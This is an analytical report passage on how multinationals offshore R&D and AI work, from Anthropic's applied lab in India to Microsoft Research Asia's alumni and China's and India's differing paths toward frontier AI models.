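A company can take this only so far, because engineers who know very little about the rest of a project cannot contribute much. Multinationals therefore also spend money on sharing knowledge between their sites. Managers told Branstetter and colleagues about staff exchanges, regular videoconferences and internal systems for finding a specialist in another country.

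As a site gains experience, it may also take on a larger share of a product. Intel established an R&D centre in India in 1998. *The Offshoring of Innovation* (Hira, 2008) reports that Intel's Bangalore engineers did about half the work on an experimental high-speed processor in 2007, and that in 2008 the company presented a server processor designed entirely in India.

An engineer can build a product on a finished AI model by sending it requests over the internet, without seeing its weights or knowing how the developer trained it. The developer can therefore employ people abroad to adapt its models for local customers and give those employees little more access than a customer has.

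### Capability centres and AI offices in India

Foreign companies do much of their Indian engineering in their own global capability centres, whereas Indian outsourcing firms such as Infosys and Wipro serve many clients. Capability centres grew quickly in the 2000s. Microsoft's development centre in India had 120 people in 2003 and more than 1,500 by 2008, when it was the company's largest outside the United States. Intel had about 2,500 R&D workers in India, and General Motors had a research laboratory in Bangalore where more than 70% of researchers held a doctorate. Hira took these examples mostly from company statements and the business press, because American companies did not have to report their R&D by country in their accounts.

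The work in these centres ranges from routine maintenance to advanced design. Ashish Arora and Alfonso Gambardella argued in 2005 that most of the software work moving to India was production, while design stayed in the United States. Intel's server processor was an exception even then. The sums involved are now much larger, and much of the R&D that US-based companies perform in India presumably takes place in capability centres.

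Large R&D teams still cost less abroad. Heston and Zwetsloot cite a 2013 National Science Foundation survey in which US information and communications companies spent nearly twice as much per R&D employee at home as abroad.

Usage data provide some evidence about AI work in India. Anthropic reports that nearly half of the use of its AI model, Claude, in India is for computing and mathematical tasks such as building applications and modernising older systems. This suggests that people there do a great deal of software engineering with AI, which is different from developing new models. However, Anthropic is promoting its product, and the figure covers students and start-ups as well as capability centres.

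Anthropic has also partnered with companies that do such engineering for others. La República's *Anthropic lanzará un laboratorio de IA aplicada en India* (2026) mentions two Indian firms, HCL Tech and Hexaware. Cognizant, another large IT services company, is giving Claude to 350,000 employees worldwide.

Anthropic's presence in India is an example of what an AI developer does and does not move abroad. Anthropic opened an office in Bengaluru in February 2026, its second in Asia after Tokyo. India was already the second-largest market for Claude.ai, the company's chat service. By August Anthropic had announced three senior hires for India: a managing director, a head of policy and external affairs, and a head of applied AI. Lakshmi T (2026), in *Explained*, describes adoption by Indian companies as the main aim. The office helps customers design and build products that use Claude.

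Some work in India also contributes to future models. Anthropic has been collecting better training data in ten Indian languages, in what it calls a company-wide effort. It is also working with Indian non-profits to test how well models handle local questions about farming and law, and the results will guide later training.

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic announced that it would open an "applied frontier AI lab" in India in early 2027. Prokerala's *Anthropic to open applied frontier AI lab in India in early 2027* (2026) reports that a small team of local engineers will start with a few projects alongside government agencies, research institutions and non-profits. These could include making public services easier to access, strengthening cyber defences, and helping health workers, farmers and teachers in their own languages. The team will work with Anthropic's staff in other countries.

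Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic to Open an Applied Frontier AI Lab in India* that the laboratory's engineers, in Bengaluru and Delhi, will apply existing models to problems that the Indian partners choose, rather than do open-ended research. Despite its name, the laboratory will not build frontier models. *Anthropic计划在印度设立应用前沿AI实验室，预计2027年初运营* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体, specifies that the plan involves no development of foundation models, the general-purpose models that underlie AI products. In the OECD's terms, most of the work sounds like experimental development, perhaps with some applied research. A count like CSET's would still add one AI laboratory to India's total.

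Anthropic is placing engineers, customer support and local testing in India, but not the development of new models. Indian customers can use Claude through Amazon's cloud service, on servers in India where Anthropic rents capacity. Those servers need the model weights to answer requests, so a copy must be in the country while the model is running. That does not mean Anthropic's Indian staff can copy or change the weights.

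Outlook Business' *After OpenAI and Google, Anthropic Plans India Foray with B'luru Office* presents Anthropic as following two competitors into India. Google, which owns Google DeepMind, planned a wider role for its Indian researchers than Anthropic, whose new laboratory has a purely applied purpose. When Google announced its Bangalore AI laboratory in 2019, it said the team would advance fundamental computer science and AI research and apply that research to practical problems and Google's products. Heston and Zwetsloot therefore classed the laboratory as doing basic research, applied research and development, although the announcement does not show how staff later divided their time. OpenAI's presence in India does not show that it does research there, because a developer can open an office only to win customers.

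### The dispute over the home country

Economists disagree about whether research offshoring weakens a company's home country. Hira, writing for the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank in Washington, argued that the United States could lose capabilities that do not show up in a company's profits. American engineers used to be the first to work with new tools that their employers developed, but global companies now share these tools with foreign offices much sooner. Engineers also start companies, so a country with fewer engineers may later have fewer new businesses. And if companies do the follow-up work abroad, government spending on research may create fewer jobs at home.

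Enrolment in American bachelor's programmes in computer science fell by half from 2002 to 2007, and Hira attributed part of the fall to students' fear that the jobs would move abroad. The dot-com crash at nearly the same time also put students off, but Hira argued that it could not be the whole explanation, because enrolment stayed low after the job market improved.

Some of Hira's examples are about who benefits within the United States. IBM gave some American employees severance pay only if they trained their foreign replacements. Craig Barrett, then head of Intel, said the company could succeed without hiring another American. If Barrett was right, we could infer little about the prospects of American engineers from Intel's success.

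Branstetter and colleagues are more optimistic. They write that fears of a "hollowing out" of American innovation "may be overstated", because foreign laboratories usually add to work in the United States instead of replacing it. In their data, research programmes in developing countries rely heavily on American inventors at first and less over time. Even in the oldest programmes, their measure of American input generally stays above 30%. They also cite a finding by Gary Hufbauer, Theodore Moran and Lindsay Oldenski that US multinationals with no R&D abroad also do none at home.

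They also argue more broadly that new ideas may be getting harder to find, because each generation has more existing knowledge to master before it can add anything. If so, rich countries need more researchers just to maintain the same rate of progress, and China and India can supply them. Other countries would also benefit from the resulting inventions.

This evidence makes a sudden collapse of American research look unlikely, but it does not rule out the slower loss Hira had in mind. A minimum of 30% American input shows that foreign teams still need colleagues in the United States, but not how many people the company employs there or whether junior engineers can still get the experience they need to become senior ones. Hufbauer and colleagues' finding may simply reflect that large, innovative companies do research everywhere. The domestic share of R&D also fell between 1989 and 2015, even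 though total spending grew.

The two sides are also partly discussing different things. Branstetter and colleagues mostly measure the strength of American companies, whereas Hira is concerned with what people in the United States can do. The ITIF and NCSES figures show that these don't always change together. American firms increased their share of global R&D in advanced industries in the decade to 2024, even as China overtook the United States as a location for R&D.

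Amar Bhidé thought location matters less. He argued that America's main advantage is in turning ideas into businesses, so it can benefit from research that other countries pay for. Ralph Gomory took nearly the opposite view and wanted the tax system to reward companies that create high-value jobs in the United States. Bhidé's argument is stronger when a company can use published research without having employed the researchers than when the important knowledge is tacit, as much of the know-how behind training AI models seems to be.

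The effect on the home country also depends on what would have happened without the foreign office. A Microsoft Research representative told Heston and Zwetsloot that some of the people the company was hiring in China and India were "the exact same people" it would normally have hired in the United States, but they could not get visas. In those cases, an American laboratory could not have hired the same people instead. An office that replaces an existing American team does move jobs abroad, but total R&D spending does not distinguish between the two situations.

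Hira asked in 2008 whether the work moving abroad was "advanced or mundane" and called on the government to collect the data needed to find out. A survey could cover how many research staff companies have in each country, which type of research those staff do, and who sets their agenda. It would need to follow individual projects over time. It would support Branstetter and colleagues if a company's American team usually grows after the company starts similar work in India, and Hira if the team usually shrinks and its members leave the field.

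Even then, a company might expand in both countries because business was good. Researchers would need an event that made foreign research more attractive without directly affecting hiring in the United States. A new tax break for research in India would be better than visa cuts, which also reduce the supply of engineers in the United States. Researchers could then check whether companies that already had Indian laboratories when the tax break began went on to do more research in the United States than similar companies without them.

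Jobs and patents might change within a few years, but a loss of start-ups or experienced engineers could take much longer to appear. Researchers would therefore also need to follow the careers of American engineers whose employers expanded abroad, including how many later founded companies. For AI, they would need to know where companies employ the people who design and run the training of new models, since an applied laboratory abroad can grow for years without any of that work leaving headquarters.

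## How foreign laboratories build skills in the host country

Foreign laboratories mostly hire local engineers, and many of those engineers later take their know-how to other jobs in the host country. Patents record only part of this transfer, so individual careers are useful evidence too.

### How knowledge leaves a laboratory

Most of the learning starts on the job. New graduates pick up technical skills from colleagues, along with habits such as how to choose a problem and when to give up on it. In Microsoft's *Growing a generation of computer scientists*, an anniversary article from 2018, Baining Guo, a senior researcher at the company's Beijing laboratory, says researchers there made a habit of trying to break each other's ideas. Local staff also learn to manage. ITIF's *US Technology Companies Should Keep Operating in China*, published in May 2026, cites a survey by the American Chamber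 of Commerce in China, which found that at least three-quarters of the top managers were Chinese at 93% of the chamber's technology and R&D-intensive members.

This training takes years, and engineers learn more from running a whole project than from doing routine maintenance or designing a single component.

Other firms benefit when trained researchers leave a foreign laboratory. A local company that hires one gains years of know-how at once, though the researcher may not leave for many years. MacroPolo's *The Chinese Talent Behind Your Favorite Generative AI Product* (2023) gives two examples from Microsoft's Beijing laboratory. Jingdong Wang worked there for 14 years before joining the search company Baidu, and Weiying Ma for 15 years before joining ByteDance, which owns TikTok. A foreign company can slow such departures with higher pay or legal restrictions, and researchers have little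 reason to leave if no local employer does similar work.

Researchers also move from domestic companies to foreign ones. *Innovation catalysts* (Crescenzi, Dyèvre and Neffke, 2020) followed inventors outside the United States who had at least two American patents in the same region and field, at least one of them for a foreign company. Of these inventors, 17% moved from a domestic company to a foreign one, and about 9% moved the other way. A host country can therefore lose some of its best industrial researchers to foreign laboratories, at least for a while.

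Former employees sometimes start companies. They bring technical knowledge, management experience and contacts, and can hire former colleagues. This process is usually slow. Jiang Daxin worked at Microsoft for 16 years and now runs StepFun, a Shanghai developer of AI models, according to The Washington Times (2025). Founders also need investors and customers, which a laboratory does not provide.

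Internships and university partnerships reach people whom the company never employs permanently. A doctoral student can do research at a company laboratory while earning a degree from a local university, then join a local firm within a few years of starting there. Microsoft's Beijing laboratory also funded young scholars and helped universities design courses. Those courses can train many more students than the laboratory could host, and they continue even if the company leaves. The main limits are the number of places and how willing the company is to let outsiders see its work.

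Published research spreads fastest. Microsoft's Asian laboratory had published more than 5,000 papers by mid-2018. But a student in Boston can read the same papers as a student in Beijing, so publication alone gives the host country little advantage. Readers also need enough expertise to repeat the work, and companies can keep their most valuable results secret.

Finally, a host government can require foreign companies to transfer technology. ITIF reports that when Ford wanted to open a factory in China, the government required it to open a laboratory with at least 150 Chinese engineers. A contract can transfer patents and designs on the day it takes effect, but learning to use them well takes longer. Many foreign companies also formed joint ventures with Chinese partners. *How do Multinationals Impact China's Technology?* (Ma and Zhang, 2024) cites research by Jie Bai and colleagues showing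 that Chinese carmakers in joint ventures improved their own vehicles by learning from their foreign partners. A company that expects to lose its technology this way may bring less of it to the host country.

### What multinationals added to Chinese manufacturing

Ma and Zhang tried to measure how much of China's technology came from foreign companies. They used official records of every company registered in China up to 2015 to identify 455,226 with at least 30% foreign ownership. They then matched these companies and their foreign parents to 2.3 million Chinese corporate patents filed between 2000 and 2015 and later granted.

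The affiliates accounted for 5.6% of the patents and their foreign parents for 18.1%. Nearly all the affiliates' patents came from work done in China, while 88% of the parents' patents had a foreign address. Foreign companies were therefore both bringing in technology from abroad and inventing some in China.

Affiliates sold only about 10% of their patents to domestic firms, and their parent companies sold about 2%. Licences were even rarer. But joint ventures held more than a third of the affiliates' patents, and Ma and Zhang assumed in their main calculation that the Chinese partner gained all of that technology.

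To look for spillovers, Ma and Zhang measured how similar each Chinese firm's patents were to each multinational's across 132 fields. They expected a Chinese battery maker, for example, to learn more from a foreign battery maker than from a drug company. Chinese manufacturers did patent more when multinationals in similar fields patented more. Growth in a field could have raised both, so they also used changes in China's investment rules after it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and the link remained. In a separate test based on growth in the number of affiliates, the link remained for the parent companies' patents, but the estimate for the affiliates' own patents was close to zero.

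Ma and Zhang then built a model of 61 economies and the rest of the world, in which companies decide how much research to do and where to use the results. In simplified form, China's new ideas each year are:

new ideas = research efficiency × (ideas owned by Chinese firms + 1.44 × foreign ideas in use in China)^0.05 × (number of researchers)^0.5

Spillovers enter through the foreign ideas in the brackets. Their immediate effect is small because the exponent, which Ma and Zhang took from earlier research, is 0.05. With the same number of researchers, doubling the total in the brackets gives about 3.5% more new ideas a year, but the extra ideas accumulate.

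The model treats technology-transfer requirements separately. A company chooses how fully to use an idea in China, written as q, where 0 is not at all and 1 is fully. If the idea is worth V at full use, the company keeps:

(1 − ηq^ψ) × q × V

The term ηq^ψ is the share of an idea that passes to Chinese firms, and it rises steeply with q, the intensity with which the foreign company uses the idea in China. The company does best by choosing the q at which this share equals 1/(ψ + 1). Ma and Zhang estimate ψ at 7.7, so about 11.5% of the idea passes to Chinese firms and q is only 0.31. Foreign companies use their ideas in China at less than a third of full intensity to avoid passing too much to Chinese firms.

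The table shows what would have happened in three alternative histories, averaged over 2000 to 2015.

| Change to the model | All ideas owned by Chinese firms | Ideas Chinese firms generated themselves | China's manufacturing output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No multinationals in China | −27.3% | +6.3% | −13.7% |
| Multinationals, but no spillovers | −4.8% | −10.6% | 0.0% |
| Multinationals, but no technology-transfer requirement | −37.3% | −1.5% | +10.4% |

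Without multinationals, China would have had fewer ideas even though its own firms would have produced more, because Chinese firms also own ideas that they got from foreign companies. The results imply that of every 100 ideas Chinese firms owned, they had produced roughly 68 themselves and got 32 through transfers. Without multinationals, the 32 would disappear and the 68 would grow to between 72 and 73, so the total would be about 27% smaller.

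Chinese firms produce more in that case because they have fewer competitors. They lose the spillovers, but they make larger profits from their inventions and so have more reason to do research. If only the spillovers disappear, Chinese firms still compete with foreign firms but learn less from them, so they produce 10.6% fewer ideas. In this model, competition from multinationals discouraged Chinese firms from inventing more than spillovers helped them invent.

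Without the technology-transfer requirement, multinationals would have brought more technology to China and manufacturing output would have been 10.4% higher, but Chinese firms would have owned far fewer ideas. China's real income would have been only 1.2% higher, because the foreign companies would have sent much of the extra profit home. A government that cared mainly about owning technology could reasonably have kept the requirement.

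These results depend heavily on how much technology passed through joint ventures. When Ma and Zhang counted only patent sales and licences as transfers, removing multinationals reduced China's stock of ideas by 16.4%, and Chinese firms' own ideas fell by 0.9% instead of rising. Under this narrower definition, multinationals still appeared to add to China's technology but no longer appeared to hold back domestic invention.

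Applying the 27.3% figure to Chinese AI would be a mistake, because the model covers manufacturing and ends in 2015, before large AI models existed. Foreign companies' patents in advanced fields were mostly for smartphones and semiconductors. Ma and Zhang also did not measure what employees took with them when they changed jobs, which is probably the most important way a software laboratory passes on skills.

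### Why technology leaders may teach less

Governments often compete to attract the most technologically advanced companies. But these companies have the most to lose if their knowledge reaches competitors, and less to learn from local firms. Crescenzi and colleagues tested whether these companies therefore produce fewer spillovers.

Crescenzi and colleagues used American patents from 1975 to 2012 to study 37 fields of technology in regions outside the United States. For each region and field, they looked for the first time local inventors patented for a foreign company from a rich country, and treated this as the arrival of foreign research. They matched 3,134 of these arrivals, from 1985 to 2007, with regions in other countries that had no foreign research in the same field but had similar income, education and population. They then compared patenting in the two groups from five years before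 the arrival to five years after it.

The two groups of regions had followed similar paths before the foreign company arrived. Five years afterwards, the regions with foreign research had about 16% more patents than expected, excluding the first company's own. Domestic firms' patents were about 7% higher, and the rest of the increase came from other foreign companies that arrived later. Where Crescenzi and colleagues could match patents to known investment projects, the investment preceded the patents by 1.7 years on average. This suggests that a host country may wait six or seven years after the initial investment to see an effect of this size.

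The effect also depended on which company came. Crescenzi and colleagues defined technology leaders as the 5% of companies with the most patents in their field between 1975 and 1985. Domestic firms' patents rose by about 9% when a company from the bottom 80% arrived, but the estimates imply a change of only about 1% when a leader arrived.

Leaders also had weaker links with the local economy. Their inventors were 1.6 percentage points less likely to move to domestic firms, against an average of about 9%. Leaders were about half as likely as other foreign companies to share a patent with a domestic firm, and they brought more inventors from their home countries. They also tended to choose regions with lower incomes and less schooling, where local firms were less able to absorb outside knowledge.

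The location of these laboratories makes the result harder to interpret. Leaders may guard their knowledge well, or they may have fewer capable neighbours. Crescenzi and colleagues controlled for income and education, but they could not determine how much each explanation contributed. They also acknowledge that something else, such as a better local university, might have both attracted the foreign company and raised local patenting.

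The estimates also differ by region, with domestic firms' patents rising by 13% in East Asia and 4% in Europe and Central Asia. The estimate for South Asia was too imprecise to support strong conclusions about India. The study ranked companies using patents they filed before 1986, when Microsoft had hardly begun to patent, so it does not show how a laboratory like Microsoft's would behave.

### Microsoft Research Asia

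In November 1998, Microsoft announced a Beijing laboratory called Microsoft Research, China (Microsoft, 1998). The company planned to spend $80 million on it over six years and expand its staff from five to 100. Its first head was the speech recognition researcher Kai-Fu Lee. Microsoft wanted to adapt computing to the Chinese market and gain access to Chinese researchers. The laboratory worked on speech, vision, graphics and language.

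Training people in China was part of the plan for foreign research centres from the beginning. Wu Jichuan, the minister for the information industry, said the centres would speed up the development of information technology in China and help train scientists. Microsoft promised to work with the government and local universities to support a strong Chinese industry.

Microsoft's laboratory was more open than the technology leaders in Crescenzi and colleagues' study tended to be. It was close to several of China's best universities and published much of its work. Microsoft funded all of the research itself, and Eric Chang, one of the laboratory's directors, said that researchers could concentrate on long-term problems without having to look for grants. Working there was good training for an academic career or for leading research at another company.

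By 2018, Microsoft counted about 7,000 alumni around the world. It did not say how many had been interns or how many still worked in China. Guo said the laboratory had trained people for "the wider internet industry in China" as well as for Microsoft. According to some, Guo added, more than half of China's technology leaders had come from there.

A later survey suggests a smaller share, at least in AI. The newsletter The Wire China looked at 52 senior figures in Chinese AI and found that 16 had worked at Microsoft, in China or the United States, according to The Washington Times. About half had done graduate study in the West. Besides Jiang, the group included Kai-Fu Lee, who now runs the AI company 01.AI, and Wang Zhongyuan, a former Microsoft Research Asia researcher who heads the state-controlled Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Sixteen of 52 is still a lot for one foreign company,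 but a survey of successful people does not show whether Microsoft made them successful or was just good at hiring them.

### Where DeepSeek's staff trained

DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025 brought new attention to Microsoft Research Asia. The New York Post found that at least four DeepSeek employees, including the head of a department, had worked there, according to TelecomLive's *Microsoft responds to DeepSeek hiring employees from the company's 'controversial lab'*.

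Daya Guo is the clearest example of a researcher whose training at a foreign laboratory later helped Chinese companies. College Towns' *Where did the DeepSeek team study* lists Guo as a core contributor to DeepSeek's R1, with a doctorate from a joint programme between Sun Yat-sen University and Microsoft Research Asia. A profile by Tech Buzz China (2026) names Ming Zhou of Microsoft as one of Guo's two supervisors. As an intern at the laboratory, Guo worked on CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, two models for analysing computer code. Guo later helped develop DeepSeek's models for coding and mathematics, and reportedly moved to ByteDance in early 2026.

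Most of DeepSeek's staff had no known connection with the laboratory. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), a study for the Hoover Institution at Stanford University, traced the careers of people named on DeepSeek's first five papers. It used the institutions listed on their publications in OpenAlex, a public database of research, which were available for 201 of the 223 authors. Of these, 111 (55%) had only ever had Chinese affiliations, while 49 (24%) had an American one at some point. Most of the 49 had spent just one year in the United States.

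An update from the Hoover Institution (2026) covers seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions, and 80 (about 30%) had an American affiliation. Foreign experience was more common among the 31 people who had worked on all seven papers, only ten of whom had exclusively Chinese careers.

Zegart and Johnston do not explain how they classify work at an American company's laboratory in Beijing. If they count it as Chinese, some of the people "trained only in China" may have trained at Microsoft. Their database also lists Guo at Microsoft Research in the United Kingdom, although other profiles connect Guo to Microsoft's Asian laboratory.

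The database may also mix up people who share a name. The American affiliations in the 2025 study include Boston Children's Hospital, the drug company Pfizer and a maker of fuel cells, all unlikely affiliations for DeepSeek's engineers. The average author had 61 publications, a surprisingly high number for a company that hired many recent graduates. Such errors would make DeepSeek's staff look more international and more experienced than they were.

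The list of authors also extends beyond the research team. DeepSeek's V3 paper credits 30 people for data annotation and 17 for business and compliance, alongside about 150 in research and engineering. The exact percentages are uncertain, but it is safe to conclude that a large part of DeepSeek's staff trained in China. The study does not show that they did so without help from foreign companies.

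### Would China have had these researchers anyway?

Without the laboratory, most of its recruits would still have been talented graduates of good universities. Some would have emigrated, and others would have joined Chinese companies or universities sooner. So the laboratory's contribution is much smaller than everything its alumni later achieved. It consists of what they could not have learned elsewhere and the effect of keeping some of them in China.

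By the time DeepSeek was hiring, engineers could learn in many places other than foreign laboratories. Times Higher Education's *DeepSeek harnesses links with Chinese universities in talent war* quotes Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney, who says that DeepSeek's founding team and core technical staff came almost entirely from Chinese universities. Many had also worked on national AI projects in university laboratories. KrASIA's *Fresh faces, bold results* reports that DeepSeek usually considered only gold medals when it assessed applicants' competition results. High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, had assembled nearly 100 AI engineers by DeepSeek's official launch in May 2023. If Microsoft had never come to Beijing, DeepSeek might have lost a few important people, but it could probably still have found enough good engineers.

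Microsoft's laboratory in China probably mattered more in its first decade than it did later. Chinese companies did far less AI research in 2000 than in 2020, so graduates who wanted to do it had fewer other places to work at home. Some of the laboratory's early recruits later became managers and teachers, and engineers who trained entirely in China may have learned from them.

Asia Times describes a similar mix at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. Jingren Zhou, whom Alibaba chose to run its research academy, had worked for Microsoft for four years. Chang Zhou, an engineer on Qwen, studied at Fudan and Peking universities, and the article mentions no Microsoft background. A count of former Microsoft employees would miss anything Jingren Zhou taught Chang Zhou.

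Researchers could get a better estimate by comparing students whom the laboratory narrowly accepted as interns with those it narrowly rejected. If both groups had similar careers, the laboratory was mainly good at spotting talent. If the interns more often led research or founded companies, the laboratory probably taught them something valuable. The comparison would still miss any benefit both groups got from the laboratory's influence on university courses.

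The available evidence suggests that Microsoft sped up the growth of Chinese AI, especially in the early years, but not that DeepSeek depended on Microsoft.

### Did Microsoft help a rival state?

Critics argue that Microsoft should not have run the laboratory. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Microsoft Aided an Adversary's AI Ambitions* calls the laboratory a "finishing school for China's tech elite". It argues that, in return for talent and market access, Microsoft trained a generation of Chinese AI experts and passed on knowledge and tools that strengthened China's military and surveillance. It names ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, and Tang Xiao'ou of the AI company SenseTime among those who passed through Microsoft's laboratories. It also accuses Microsoft of complying with Chinese censorship.

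The Wire China's survey provides some evidence of a connection with security work. The 52 people in it included employees of 22 companies, eight of which the US government had sanctioned for working with the Chinese military or for their role in repressing Uyghurs. But not everyone in the survey had worked at Microsoft, and a sanctioned company may employ a former Microsoft researcher without using anything from Microsoft. To show that the laboratory helped the military directly, critics would need to trace a particular method, tool or project. The claim that it trained people who later joined such companies is much easier to support.

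According to Analytics Insight's *Microsoft denies AI talent leak to China's DeepSeek*, Microsoft said that its former employees could not have been instrumental in DeepSeek's rapid rise and that it had clear internal safeguards. The Hoover figures support the first claim, since most of DeepSeek's staff came from elsewhere. Employees who leave still take their skills with them, even if safeguards protect files and source code.

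Microsoft also stressed its own gains. Harry Shum, then a Microsoft executive, said in 2018 that the team in China had contributed to nearly every Microsoft product. The company's face login for Windows and its translation service both used work from the laboratory. Chang said that former employees often remained Microsoft's partners when they founded companies or became professors. Chang called this network one of the laboratory's greatest contributions to Chinese research, though critics could also cite it as evidence for their side.

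ITIF makes a broader case for American companies operating in China. It argues that they earn money there that would otherwise go to Chinese competitors, and can spend it on research elsewhere. It adds that they learn what Chinese customers and competitors are doing, and that Chinese firms that build on American software find it expensive to switch. It also argues that American laboratories can be an "offramp" through which talented people leave the Chinese system and contribute to the West. ITIF concedes that some American investment trained engineers who now compete with American companies.

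The argument about sales is weaker when applied to a research laboratory. If Ford leaves, another carmaker can supply its customers, but Chinese firms in 1998 could not so easily have replaced a well-funded laboratory for basic AI research. That is why the training it offered was valuable to China.

Some researchers did leave the Beijing laboratory. Jianfeng Gao led its language research from 2000 to 2005 and later ran Microsoft's deep learning group, and OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 cites Gao's work. MacroPolo calculates that Chinese researchers made up nearly a fifth of GPT-4's core contributors. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) tracked a group of Chinese AI researchers who had worked at American institutions and found that 87 were still at such institutions six years later. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors.

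These figures show how much American AI has gained from Chinese researchers in general. Most of the Chinese contributors to GPT-4 had graduate degrees from American universities, and MacroPolo does not say how many had worked for Microsoft in Beijing. American universities could have attracted many of them without a laboratory in China.

Microsoft could help settle part of this disagreement by publishing how many of its 7,000 alumni moved to the United States, how many stayed in China, and whether this changed over time. The laboratory may have become less useful as a route out of China. ITIF cites reports that Silicon Valley no longer attracts Chinese engineers as it once did, and concludes that American companies need to be in China to recruit them. But if these engineers prefer to stay in China, more of what they learn at an American laboratory will stay there too.

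Even with those numbers, people could disagree about how to weigh the gains. It is hard to compare a commercial product that earns Microsoft money with a surveillance system that helps the Chinese police. It also matters whether a laboratory does basic research for publication or teaches engineers unpublished methods for training a frontier model.

Microsoft has been reducing its presence in China, as AsiaOne's *Microsoft retreats in China, but AI boom helps it keep a window open* (2026) reports, but it still does research there. In September 2026 it appointed Zhang Qi to chair its Asia-Pacific R&D group, according to Caijing's *微软亚太研发集团主席换届 张祺博士接任* (2026). If Microsoft left entirely, it would stop training people in China, but its remaining researchers would be free to take what they had learned to other employers. Chinese AI companies would be among the most likely to hire them.

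## Why China came close to the frontier and India did not

By 2023, US-based companies were doing more R&D in India than in China. If foreign research offices were enough to produce a frontier developer, India should have had at least as good a chance as China. However, Microsoft Research Asia did basic research in Beijing, while foreign offices in India mostly did applied work and development. China also had advantages that foreign companies do not bring, such as rich technology firms of its own. The two countries differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot show exactly how much each difference mattered.

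### The gap between Chinese and American models

How close China is to the frontier depends on the test. Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models, combines many test results into one index. On 8 December 2026, the ten highest-ranked models all came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, ranked twelfth with 47 points, 18 behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The gap was 4 points in January.

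Part of the increase comes from a change in the index. Non-public questions now carry 60% of the weight, and complex tasks for AI agents, which work through many steps on their own, carry 55%. The new version revealed weaknesses in Chinese models in scientific research and software engineering. American developers also improved faster than Chinese ones. In little more than a month, the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1, which widened the gap from 12 points to 18.

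The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can attack computer networks. In July 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this gap has "broadly held". Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in October, performed about as well on three simulated networks as an Anthropic model from June. In April, CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI, ran a broader set of tests and put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind.

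The state-run China Daily gave a much smaller figure in October. Its *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. This percentage is hard to convert into time, because two models can score almost the same on an easy test and very differently on a hard one. Four to eight months is a fair summary of the gap for most of 2026, though it may have grown since, judging by the Artificial Analysis scores.

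Chinese models have also lost much of their price advantage. In the same Artificial Analysis tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at an average cost of $1.01 per task, while GLM-5.4, from the Beijing company Z.ai, scored 42 at $5.08 per task.

Some of China's progress may come from copying. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of an existing one, which is far cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of Chinese models' apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American ones. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, reports that DeepSeek's R1 is widely believed to have drawn on OpenAI's know-how, through either distillation or conversations at Silicon Valley parties.

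Distillation does little to explain why China did better than India, though, because Indian developers can also use American models and download Chinese ones. A developer still needs skilled engineers and a lot of chips to turn another company's outputs into a competitive model.

### Who could pay for training

China had large technology companies that could afford to train models and had uses for them. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. That is less than the roughly $80 billion Microsoft spent on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone, but per year it is nearly 70 times the budget of the IndiaAI Mission, the Indian government's main AI programme. The cabinet approved the mission in March 2024, and the Carnegie Endowment gives its budget as about $1.3 billion over five years.

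Large Indian technology companies such as Infosys and Wipro build and run software for clients, which they can do with someone else's AI model. China's Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance run online services with hundreds of millions of users, so they already had large data centres and a direct use for better AI before chatbots became popular. For an Indian outsourcing firm, training a frontier model would have been an expensive gamble outside its main business.

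Smaller Chinese developers found money elsewhere. The hedge fund High-Flyer funded DeepSeek. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in 2019. CAISI reports that the company was worth $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and $65 billion by mid-July. Its revenue in 2025 was only $105 million, so investors were paying for expected growth.

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American frontier developers with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese ones. China can therefore lose any one of its developers without much damage, although all the Chinese developers need the same scarce chips.

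The Chinese state also contributed. Egan estimates that it has invested close to $100 billion in domestic chip production through a national fund, and the House Homeland Security Committee argues that state policy and capital support the spread of China's open-weight models. It is less clear how much state money improved the models themselves. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the bans on exporting advanced chips to China. But Brookings lists limited capital as a constraint on Chinese start-ups. DeepSeek may be unusual because it had a hedge fund behind it.

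### Universities and returning researchers

Most of the people who built China's leading AI models, including Z.ai's founders and much of DeepSeek's staff, came from Chinese universities. China had also spent a much larger share of its GDP on research than India for years before large language models appeared.

India's universities produce many excellent engineers, which is why foreign companies went there. But many Indian engineers emigrated, and many who stayed could take well-paid jobs in foreign companies' offices. Those offices may have made it harder for Indian start-ups to hire, though they also trained people who could later join those start-ups. The Carnegie Endowment still lists talent and research among the gaps in India's AI industry.

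Researchers who returned from abroad also helped China, where many senior figures in AI had done graduate study in the West. But Indian engineers return home too, so their return does not show that China benefited more than India. A fair comparison would require tracing the careers of staff at Indian AI developers, as the Hoover Institution did for DeepSeek.

### The protected home market

China kept out many of the American companies that might have dominated its internet. Google closed its mainland Chinese search engine in 2010, and the authorities block Facebook and many other foreign services. Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent therefore faced less foreign competition at home as they grew. American companies operate much more freely in India, so an Indian developer has to compete with the world's best models for customers as soon as it launches.

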